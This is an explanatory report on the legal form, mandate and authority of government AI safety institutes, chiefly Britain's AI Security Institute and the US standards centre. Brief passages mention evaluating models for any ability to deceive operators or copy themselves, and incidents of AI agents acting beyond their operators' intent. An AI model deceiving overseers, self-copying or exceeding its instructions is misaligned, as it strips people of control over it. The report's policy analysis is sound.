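# Legal questions facing a government AI safety institute in its early years

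## What a government AI safety institute does and which legal questions it meets

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises ministers on its findings. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is part of the federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both began with an announcement rather than legislation, so their founders had to work out, often after testing had begun, what legal status the institute had, what agreements it could sign, and what it could ask of the companies whose models it wanted to examine.

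### What institutes do

Most of the work revolves around evaluations, as Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found when they compared the early bodies. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, especially in ways that could cause serious harm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023), in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, listed what the British testers would look for first:

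- help with cyber-attacks, weapons or large-scale disinformation;
- harm to society, such as manipulation, privacy breaches or biased outputs;
- weaknesses in the safeguards that are supposed to stop misuse;
- signs that people could lose control of a system, for instance an ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself.

The department (DSIT) also said that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The scientific reason for this caution is that a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. The legal reason is that people rely on a certificate of safety and blame whoever issued it when things go wrong.

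Institutes also do research, much of it on how to test better. UK AISI gives away some of its evaluation software, including a tool named Inspect, and funds outside researchers. The US centre focuses more on guidelines and standards, which are agreed ways of building, securing or measuring a system. In February 2026 it began work on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In November it asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US government's abbreviation for super intelligence, and uplift is how much a model helps someone with a task beyond what they could manage without it. These standards are voluntary and gain legal force only if a law or contract refers to them.

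A safety institute also advises the government. In September 2026 the British AI minister gave Parliament UK AISI's estimate of how fast models were improving at cyber tasks. Every five months since late 2024, the best models had become able to handle tasks twice as long with reliable success, and the newest ones were well above that trend (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In November the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They told him that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs and announced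 a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked AI companies to be transparent, though they were free to decline, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Institutes differ greatly in size. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October the British government promised its institute a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

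### Why testers depend on developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training and keeps on computers it controls. Before release, nobody else can run the model without the developer's consent. Many developers also keep the weights private after release and sell access over the internet.

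Some companies publish their models' weights. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, and the US centre assessed the model, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* notes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a tester needs no special arrangement with its developer. But by then other people have copies too, and nobody can reliably recall them. A test has to come before the release to influence it, so institutes put a lot of effort into getting pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it.

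The public version may also be the wrong one to test. A released model usually refuses to explain how to make a weapon, so testers learn something about its safeguards but little about what it could explain without them. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. An outsider could try to strip the safeguards from a public model, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model without them.

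Companies also depend on government to some extent. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run some national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company may not know which details of a pathogen or a weapon matter, and officials can't simply tell it. Voluntary testing therefore depends largely on each side providing what the other lacks.

### The first wave, and what has changed since

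In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley. The US government also announced its own AI Safety Institute that month. Japan set one up in February 2024 within an existing agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency.

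Araujo and colleagues called these three the first wave. They found that, as of October 2024, all three were technical government bodies devoted to the safety of advanced AI, with no regulatory powers. They distinguished the three from the EU AI Office, which does similar technical work but also regulates the European market. Singapore had given the role to an existing research centre, Canada had published little about its plans, and France was putting more weight on innovation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries besides the UK now have similar organisations.

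Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in setting up AI safety institutes as public bodies with no power over anyone. Powers bring procedures, appeals and political fights, so a small expert team without such powers can move faster. They also thought that government status helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused to cooperate risked stronger enforcement later.

I would put less weight on that last argument today.

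In September 2026 Britain still had no comprehensive AI statute, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. UK AISI kept its pre-deployment access through the years without one, so companies evidently had reasons to cooperate besides the expectation of a law, perhaps including free expert testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri rate the institute's work highly but warn that a model built on developers' goodwill has come under threat.

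Some other parts of the 2024 description still hold, and some do not. The American institute had published no overview of its evaluations at that time; by May 2026 it had completed more than 40. Both the British and the American bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. The US centre's tasks now include assessing foreign competitors' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it is no longer well described as having a mandate devoted to safety. The institutes still lack regulatory powers. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. But the committee wants a new regulator to hold the enforcement powers and UK AISI to keep supplying technical evidence, according to Society for Computers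 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Some legal distinctions

A government's policy is what it wants done, and legal authority is the rule of law that permits a public body to do it or spend money on it. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a public body generally has to point to a source of power, and a court can overturn a decision that has none. Some countries are stricter about this than others. A US agency gets its authority from Congress, while British ministers can do many ordinary things, such as signing contracts, under common-law powers that no statute lists. A public body needs little authority to write a report, but it needs a statute to force a company to hand over an unreleased model, even if a minister has said in a speech that it will do so.

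A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written record of what the parties intend to do, and usually states that it is not legally binding. NIST signed one with the US Department of Energy's Office of Science in 2026 to coordinate research. An MoU suits two parts of the same government because they are unlikely to sue each other. Enforceability matters more when the other party is an AI developer. If the company stops sending models, an institute with only a non-binding MoU has no claim for breach. If the institute leaks a trade secret, the company will want an obligation it can enforce. Many documents include binding confidentiality clauses in an otherwise non-binding text, so the wording matters more than the title.

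A voluntary agreement is one that nobody had to sign, but once signed, it may bind both sides for years. "Voluntary" therefore does not mean "non-binding", although people often use the words interchangeably.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Companies and many public bodies have it. A unit of a department normally does not, so the department or its minister signs contracts for it and answers for it in court. Such a unit is also easy to move between departments. In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and transferred responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. A company with an agreement in DSIT's name would want to know who is now bound by it.

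Legal personality is separate from legal powers. A government can create an independent corporation with no right to demand anything, or give strong powers to a minister whose officials work in an ordinary unit.

### The questions in order

Someone setting up an institute faces the following questions in roughly this order, because the earlier answers limit the later ones. For example, an institute that cannot sign contracts needs someone else to promise confidentiality on its behalf.

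| Question | Decision it forces | What happens if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What is the institute in law? | Whether to create a departmental unit, use an existing agency or set up a separate legal person | Partners do not know who signs, who pays and who answers in court |
| What is it for, and what permits it to act? | Which tasks belong in the mandate, and which legal authority supports each | A court or auditor may find that it acted or spent money without authority |
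| How does it get hold of models? | Whether to rely on goodwill, an MoU or a binding contract | A developer can delay or withhold its next model without breaking a promise |
| Can it test them lawfully? | Which permissions and precautions testers need before they begin | Testers may break the law, or a test may harm an outsider |
| How does it buy services, give grants and hire? | Which purchasing route, grant terms, pay rules and conflict-of-interest rules to use | Rival suppliers bring challenges, posts stay empty, or staff judge companies in which they have a stake |
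| What must it keep secret, and what may it publish or share abroad? | Who may see each kind of information, and who has the last word on publication | Developers stop sharing, or important findings never reach the public |
| Does it need powers in statute? | Whether to keep testing voluntary, empower the institute or create a separate regulator | Access continues to depend on the consent of the companies under test |

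The last of these questions can wait, though waiting has drawbacks, because UK AISI has worked for three years without a power to compel access. The question of lawful testing is too urgent to delay. Narayan told Parliament that in several incidents over the summer of 2026, AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, and UK AISI had itself reported one of these incidents. An institute that gives an agent hacking tools needs to know beforehand which systems the agent may access and who is responsible if it reaches others.

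Access to a model can also involve parties other than the institute and the developer. In October 2026 the British government said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", as quoted in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The wording suggests that an institute outside the United States may need to deal with the US government as well as the company that built the model.

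## Choosing a legal form and a place in government

Most governments gave their safety institutes no legal personality. The British institute began as part of a department and the American one as part of an agency, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed theirs inside existing organisations. These arrangements save time because they need no new legislation, but they also mean that another body signs the institute's contracts, employs its staff and defends it in court. The institute's legal form therefore affects the answer when a company about to lend an unreleased model asks who pays if the model leaks, or when a scientist thinking of joining asks who could dismiss her for an unwelcome finding.

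### The available forms

The simplest option is a directorate, a division of a ministry, such as UK AISI. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the courts have treated a British official's decision as the minister's own, so a claimant sues the department or the Secretary of State. The head is normally a civil servant, and civil servants are hired on merit after open competition, with some exceptions, so a minister can't simply install an ally. But no statute gives the head of UK AISI a fixed term or a right to publish. A minister can create a directorate by announcing it and finding the money, and can close it about as easily.

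Canada and Australia also put their institutes in ministries, in both cases the one responsible for industry. Canada's institute is in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, though some of its research runs through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council. Australia's is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Both departments also have staff whose job is to help AI companies grow.

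The US centre is one step further from the minister because it is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce with its own director and a long scientific reputation. The Senate must confirm NIST's director, and NIST (2026) announced the confirmation of Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, in July. The head of the centre does not need Senate confirmation. NIST makes the agreements with developers, and someone with a legal claim would normally sue the United States, the department or a responsible official. The Secretary of Commerce can still intervene despite the extra layer. When NIST announced its agreements of May 2026, it said that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Secretary's directives to the centre.

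Other governments have set up their institute inside an existing organization and relied on that host's legal identity. Japan used the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. South Korea used the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and Singapore used the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Each host could already sign contracts, pay salaries and appear in court, so the new institute could start work at once. The institute also inherited the host's working practices. For example, university researchers expect to publish and may lack security clearance, so a government that wants them to test AI models for weapons knowledge has to add its own security terms.

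A host organisation can also be given a new title while its work stays much the same. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether Singapore's centre had come to resemble the British, American and Japanese institutes in anything but its designation. An institute's form does not determine its work either. Japan's institute announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations, whereas Singapore's grew out of a research centre.

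France and India organised their institutes as networks. The French institute, INESIA, brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer INESIA, and the government said at the launch that it was not creating a new legal structure. India announced a small hub to coordinate work at universities and other partners.

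A network lets existing experts work together without a merger, but a developer can't sign a contract with it. Either one member has to sign and take responsibility for the others, or each member must promise confidentiality separately. If a trade secret then leaks, the developer first has to work out which member leaked it.

The EU AI Office, which has a unit for AI safety, is legally part of a regulator, the European Commission. The Commission signs contracts on the EU's behalf and answers for the office's decisions in the EU courts. The office is not independent of industrial policy, because it is in the Commission department for digital affairs, which also promotes European AI.

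None of these governments began with a separate statutory body, a corporation that the legislature creates with its own legal personality. Britain does have one in a related field, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Araujo and colleagues mention as a source of safety expertise outside UK AISI. The government announced the agency in February 2021, Parliament passed its Act a year later, and it opened in January 2023. UK AISI went from a taskforce to an institute in seven months. But Parliament also barred ministers from dissolving the agency by regulations during its first ten years, a protection UK AISI lacks.

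| Form | Who signs contracts and answers in court | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Whose pay and security rules apply | Independence of findings from ministers | Ease of setting up and abolishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry (UK, Canada, Australia) | The department or its minister | The department, under civil service rules | The civil service's and the department's | Weak in law, because officials act for the minister | Weeks or months to set up; a minister can close it in a reorganisation |
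| Centre in a standards agency (US) | The agency, on behalf of the federal government | The agency's or department's leadership, without a vote in the legislature | The federal government's | Weak in law, though the agency's scientific reputation gives some protection | Months to set up; the secretary can rename or move it within the limits that Congress sets |
| Unit with a public host (Japan, South Korea, Singapore) | The host | Usually the host, often after consulting the ministry that pays | The host's, plus any security terms the government adds | Depends on the host's charter and on who controls the money | Weeks, if the host is willing; ends when the money or the designation does |
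| Network (France, India) | Each member for itself, or one for all | The steering office chooses a coordinator; members keep their own heads | Each member's own | Differs from member to member | Weeks to announce; members can drift away |
| Office of a regulator (EU) | The Commission, on behalf of the EU | The Commission | The EU civil service's | Some distance from national governments, little from the Commission's leaders | Months to set up; hard to abolish once legislation gives it tasks |
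| Separate statutory body (none of these institutes) | The body itself | Often a minister appoints the board and the board appoints the chief executive | Its own, within the limits of its statute | Strongest, if the statute protects the head's tenure and the right to publish | A year or two to set up; the legislature normally has to agree to abolition |

Most countries founded their institutes through modest legal instruments. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) listed the British body as active in July 2026 and named the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that had followed it. Governments often reorganise these bodies, so each entry below gives the date up to which it is accurate.

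| Institute | Founding instrument | Home | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government announcement, November 2023 | Originally DSIT | Active in November 2026; the Cabinet Office has been responsible for it since July |
| United States | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | NIST | Active in November 2026 under an acting director |
| European Union | Commission decision, January 2024 | Commission department for digital affairs | The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives it tasks in law |
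| Japan | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Active in October 2024 |
| Singapore | Designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Designation in place in October 2024 |
| Canada | Federal budget and government announcement, 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Opened in November 2024 |
| South Korea | Government launch, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute |
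| France | Government announcement, January 2025 | Network under two government offices | Launched in January 2025 |
| India | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | Network under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Announced in January 2025 |
| Australia | Government announcement, November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Due to open in early 2026 |

An institute can have a basis in statute without having legal personality, as South Korea's does. An act of the legislature provides for the institute, so a minister would find it awkward to let it lapse, but it still relies on its host to sign contracts.

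### The British institute as part of a department

In May 2024 the British institute hired the law firm Dentons. The order form, DSIT's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2024), lists the buyer as "Department of Science Innovation & Technology (Artificial Intelligence safety Institute)". The department is the contracting party, and the brackets identify the team that wanted the advice. Dentons had to send its invoices to DSIT and comply with DSIT's security policy. If Dentons had not been paid, it would have had a claim against the department. An AI company would also have to bring its claim against the department if the institute leaked the company's secrets.

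That arrangement works smoothly until the department ceases to exist, as DSIT did in July 2026. The Dentons contract had ended by then, because it ran only to May even with its optional extension, but agreements with other parties may still have been open. Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, the government can move functions between ministers by order, along with the related property, rights and liabilities. A careful developer would still want a clause that binds any successor department and requires the government to tell it when the institute moves. Otherwise, different officials working under different security rules could take custody of its information without its knowledge.

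The institute gained a great deal from being close to ministers, especially the Prime Minister. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded each of them to let a month-old taskforce test models before release. The director of a new agency would have been very unlikely to get three chief executives to agree to that in one meeting. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch, and had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

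The AI Security Institute's staff also move easily between the institute and the rest of government. According to the institute's description of its leadership in mid-2026, the interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. People with such backgrounds know which secrets matter and whom to contact when testing turns up something alarming.

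Ministers can also negotiate with other governments on the institute's behalf. In September 2026 news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute had disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption after a US block, though ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Either way, the dispute was between governments, so an independent agency would have had to ask a minister for help.

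The drawbacks are harder to measure. Sunak's promise of access was political and therefore vague, and officials spent the following weeks working out what the companies had agreed to. According to TIME, they concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning arguments with them. The institute often withheld its results and any information about whether developers had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those reasons may be good, but the government also hoped that the same companies would invest in Britain, and outsiders could not tell whether that hope had influenced a decision not to publish.

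Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, blamed its lack of legal powers for the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, and told TIME that this pressure was hard to escape in a voluntary system. He has a point, because an institute fully independent of ministers but without the power to demand models would need the companies' goodwill just as much. It might even try harder to win that goodwill without a Prime Minister's backing.

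### The argument about independence

One argument for keeping the institute at a distance from its ministry is that DSIT promoted the British technology sector while housing the institute that looked for dangers in the sector's most important products. A finding that a model is unsafe may delay a launch, upset an investor or embarrass a minister who has just praised the company. Officials can avoid this without ordering the scientists to change a number, by asking for another round of checks or holding back the report until the model is released.

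Burnham's reorganisation has eased this conflict somewhat. The Cabinet Office coordinates government and has no particular duty to attract technology companies, and there is now a separate Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But one minister still pursues both aims. In his September statement to Parliament, Narayan spoke first of the growth AI could bring and Britain's determination to seize it, then of agents that had exceeded their instructions.

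Events at the US centre in 2026 strengthen the case for independence. In April the administration removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a *Washington Post* account that the White House had only then realised he used to work there. A recent job at a company the centre tests is a conflict of interest, but the administration could have taken the milder step of keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. The administration was also in a public dispute with the company. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without a public explanation. Raman then became acting director while keeping his job at NIST.

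Fall's short tenure also exposed a problem with placing the centre in the Commerce Department. In June, as Straight Arrow reported, the department barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to users abroad. Politico reported that Fall was behind talks with the company's executives about restoring access. The official in charge of voluntary testing was therefore negotiating over a compulsory restriction that his own department had imposed. A developer might reasonably wonder whether anything it shows the testers could be used to support the next order. This is an argument for separating an institute from any ministry that has power over the companies, whatever that ministry thinks of industry.

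The centre formally remained part of NIST, but its reporting lines then became less clear. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

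An informal reporting line is worse for accountability than a formal one. If the centre withholds a finding, Congress can question the director of NIST, who may not have made the decision. AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed. However, on 24 November NIST invited comments on the centre's draft guidance about measuring uplift. Unlike guidance on how to run a test, results for a named company's model can embarrass people, so a minister or a White House adviser would be tempted to withhold them.

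Those who favour closeness reply that an institute can't protect anyone if nobody listens to it. AP reported that some people argued a place nearer the President could bring the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some evidence suggests that distance had reduced the centre's influence. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that when the White House launched Gold Eagle in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department among the participants but left out the centre. The omission was strange because testing the cyber abilities of AI models is one of the centre's main jobs.

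In Britain the best evidence for the same view is the directors' November letter, which went straight to the Prime Minister and got his attention. An arm's-length body could have published such a letter itself, but it might have waited months for a reply. But the public read the directors' warning because Burnham wanted them to, and a Prime Minister who disliked it could have left it unpublished. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Civil servants can tell ministers in private that a voluntary system is failing, but they can't reasonably campaign for a law that the government has not decided to introduce.

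An institute can have access to secret intelligence without working for a minister's private office, which weakens the case for placing it there. NIST's developer agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and the centre convenes a taskforce of national security experts from across the government. Security clearances, suitable premises and an agreement with the intelligence agencies matter more than closeness to the President. Araujo and colleagues did think that government status may have helped institutes obtain sensitive information from other agencies, and a private laboratory would certainly struggle to get it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a danger in the national security connection itself. He told AP that the administration was framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection,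 privacy and civil rights.

The two sides are partly talking about different moments in an institute's work. Closeness helps when the institute needs a model, a secret or a hearing. Independence matters when it has a result that someone powerful would rather not see, and when that person can dismiss the head. A founder can therefore keep the unit inside government and protect those moments separately, for example by

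- giving the head a fixed term, with published grounds for dismissal;
- publishing a summary of every evaluation by a set deadline unless a listed reason, such as national security, prevents it;
- letting the head write directly to the head of government and give evidence to the legislature;
- placing the unit in a department that neither promotes the AI industry nor imposes penalties on it.

A minister can adopt all of these protections quickly, and a later minister can drop them just as quickly. Only a statute makes them hard to remove. They would still be worth adopting without one, because dropping a published rule is visible and somebody will ask why.

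The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator alongside UK AISI, which would divide the work differently. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. The institute would not have to police the companies it works with, and it could stay close to ministers. But the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence. If ministers could delay that evidence, they could slow the regulator down without giving it an order, so the committee's plan needs a rule that the regulator receives the findings at the same time as ministers.

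A unit inside an existing body is the sensible way to start for a government that needs an institute quickly, because waiting for a statute could mean missing a year or more of new models. The risk is that this temporary form becomes permanent once the institute is running and ministers are used to controlling it. South Korea reduced that risk by legislating early. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the country's institute opened, and the Act took effect in January 2026.

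## Fixing the mandate and finding legal authority for it

Once an institute has a legal form, its founders have to decide what it is for, then find the law that lets it do that work and spend public money on it. Ministers and their advisers usually write the mandate. Lawyers and finance officials look for the legal authority, sometimes after the minister has announced the mandate. Often a department has broad legal powers and its minister tells the institute to use only some of them, so a later minister can change the mandate without anyone else's approval.

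### The British mandate before and after the change of name

DSIT wrote the first British mandate in its command paper of November 2023, a policy document that ministers present to Parliament without needing its vote. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That wording lets the institute succeed by foreseeing a danger, even if nobody acts on its warning, which suits a body with no power over anyone. DSIT also left the institute free to adjust its activities within the mission.

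The scope was broad, covering both safety and security. DSIT counted biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and effects on democracy as harms to society. Its examples of possible research included ways to analyse training data for bias and to weaken filter bubbles, in which a personalised assistant mostly shows people what they already agree with.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He explained it ten days later in a written statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He gave similar reasons in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

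| Subject | Command paper, November 2023 | Statement and letter, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Understand the most serious risks, especially those with security implications |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | In scope | In scope and more prominent |
| Crime | Cyber-crime, as one form of misuse | A new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office; fraud and child sexual abuse named |
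| Bias and discrimination | Part of one of four priority areas for early tests | Outside the focus; DSIT deals with them elsewhere |
| Freedom of speech | Absent from the priorities for tests, though disinformation was there | Outside the focus |
| Manipulation and psychological harm | In scope | Not named as tasks |
| Loss of control | In scope | Still a concern, as a risk from the models themselves |
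| Which models | The most advanced, including open-source ones | Models from any country, open or closed |
| British partners named | Mostly research bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute | Mostly defence and security bodies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre |

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with DSIT's 2023 list of priorities, which included biased outputs and discrimination. What he said about freedom of speech was better supported, because policing speech had never been among the institute's priorities.

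He wrote in the statement that the institute's work did not "centre on" these subjects, and in the letter that it would "not focus on" them. Neither phrase forbids tests in these areas, so a researcher who came across discrimination while looking for something else could still report it. But the institute's focus guides its hiring and spending, so a manager with one post to fill would now have good reason to choose a specialist in online fraud over one in discrimination.

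Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from" also changed less than it seemed to, because DSIT had already included open-source systems in 2023. The emphasis on where a model was built was new. It came a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones.

None of this needed a vote. A published mandate has some legal weight in Britain because the courts expect a public body to follow its own policy unless it has a good reason not to, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015). But a minister can replace the policy. Kyle did so at a conference abroad, and Parliament received an explanation afterwards.

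### The American mandate under three names

The American mandate has changed more often. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required NIST to write guidelines for safe AI and develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities. The order didn't name an institute, but the Commerce Department announced one two days later to carry out much of the work.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute lost its mandate but kept its legal basis, because an executive order mostly directs how agencies use powers and money they already have. NIST still had its statutes and budget, so the institute continued under its old name while its staff waited to be told their purpose. The administration left the institute out of the Paris AI summit in February.

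At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep "safety" in the institute's name. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. But on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

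Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a sharp ideological break. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

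The task list that SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, took from the announcement contains evidence for both sides. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for national security risks, and a developer submitting a model would have noticed little difference. But the centre's wider aims had changed a good deal. Lutnick asked it to assess adversaries' AI systems, follow international competition in AI and help secure American dominance of technical standards. He also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which left it unclear whether testers should spend time on dangers that had not yet appeared.

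The emphasis moved again without a new name. In slides for an update in March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas:

- the spread of AI through the American economy;
- international conditions that favour American AI;
- competition with China;
- secure deployment of American AI;
- its protection from adversaries.

The list did not explicitly include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the centre kept running them. NIST had not withdrawn the 2025 task list, so there were two official accounts of the centre's purpose, with rather different priorities.

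The centre took its present name, CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST updated its main web page on the subject the next day, and the page is now titled "Super intelligence". NASA is also revising its communications, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer that NASA has updated since the order. NIST does not seem to have announced when the centre changed its name, but the change very probably came between the order and 12 October, when CNA carried a report that used the new name.

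Unlike the 2025 rename, which came with new purposes, the 2026 rename barely changed the tasks. The six items on NIST's current page match those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. An outside partner should therefore compare the task lists before drawing conclusions from the name.

Trump's order also shows the limits of this kind of change. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, it covers websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents", and does not require agencies to alter existing contracts, grants or regulations. The new term uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. A president can change the names agencies use, but the term in statutes remains "artificial intelligence" until Congress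 amends them.

Agreements with outside organisations also tend to survive a change of name. The centre's partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, dates from February 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the partnership's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The work fits the chemical weapons task in the 2025 list and would have suited the original institute equally well.

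### Legal authority in Britain

British ministers use common-law powers on behalf of the Crown. The Crown is a legal person, so it can employ people, commission research and publish reports much as a company can. In *R (New College London) v Home Secretary* (2013), Lord Sumption accepted that the Crown had general powers to carry on the ordinary business of government without a statute, but he called their extent and legal basis controversial.

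The controversy matters little for a voluntary institute, because testing a model with its developer's consent and writing a report about it take nothing away from anyone. Ministers can't use these common-law powers to override people's legal rights or to bypass an act that already covers the same subject.

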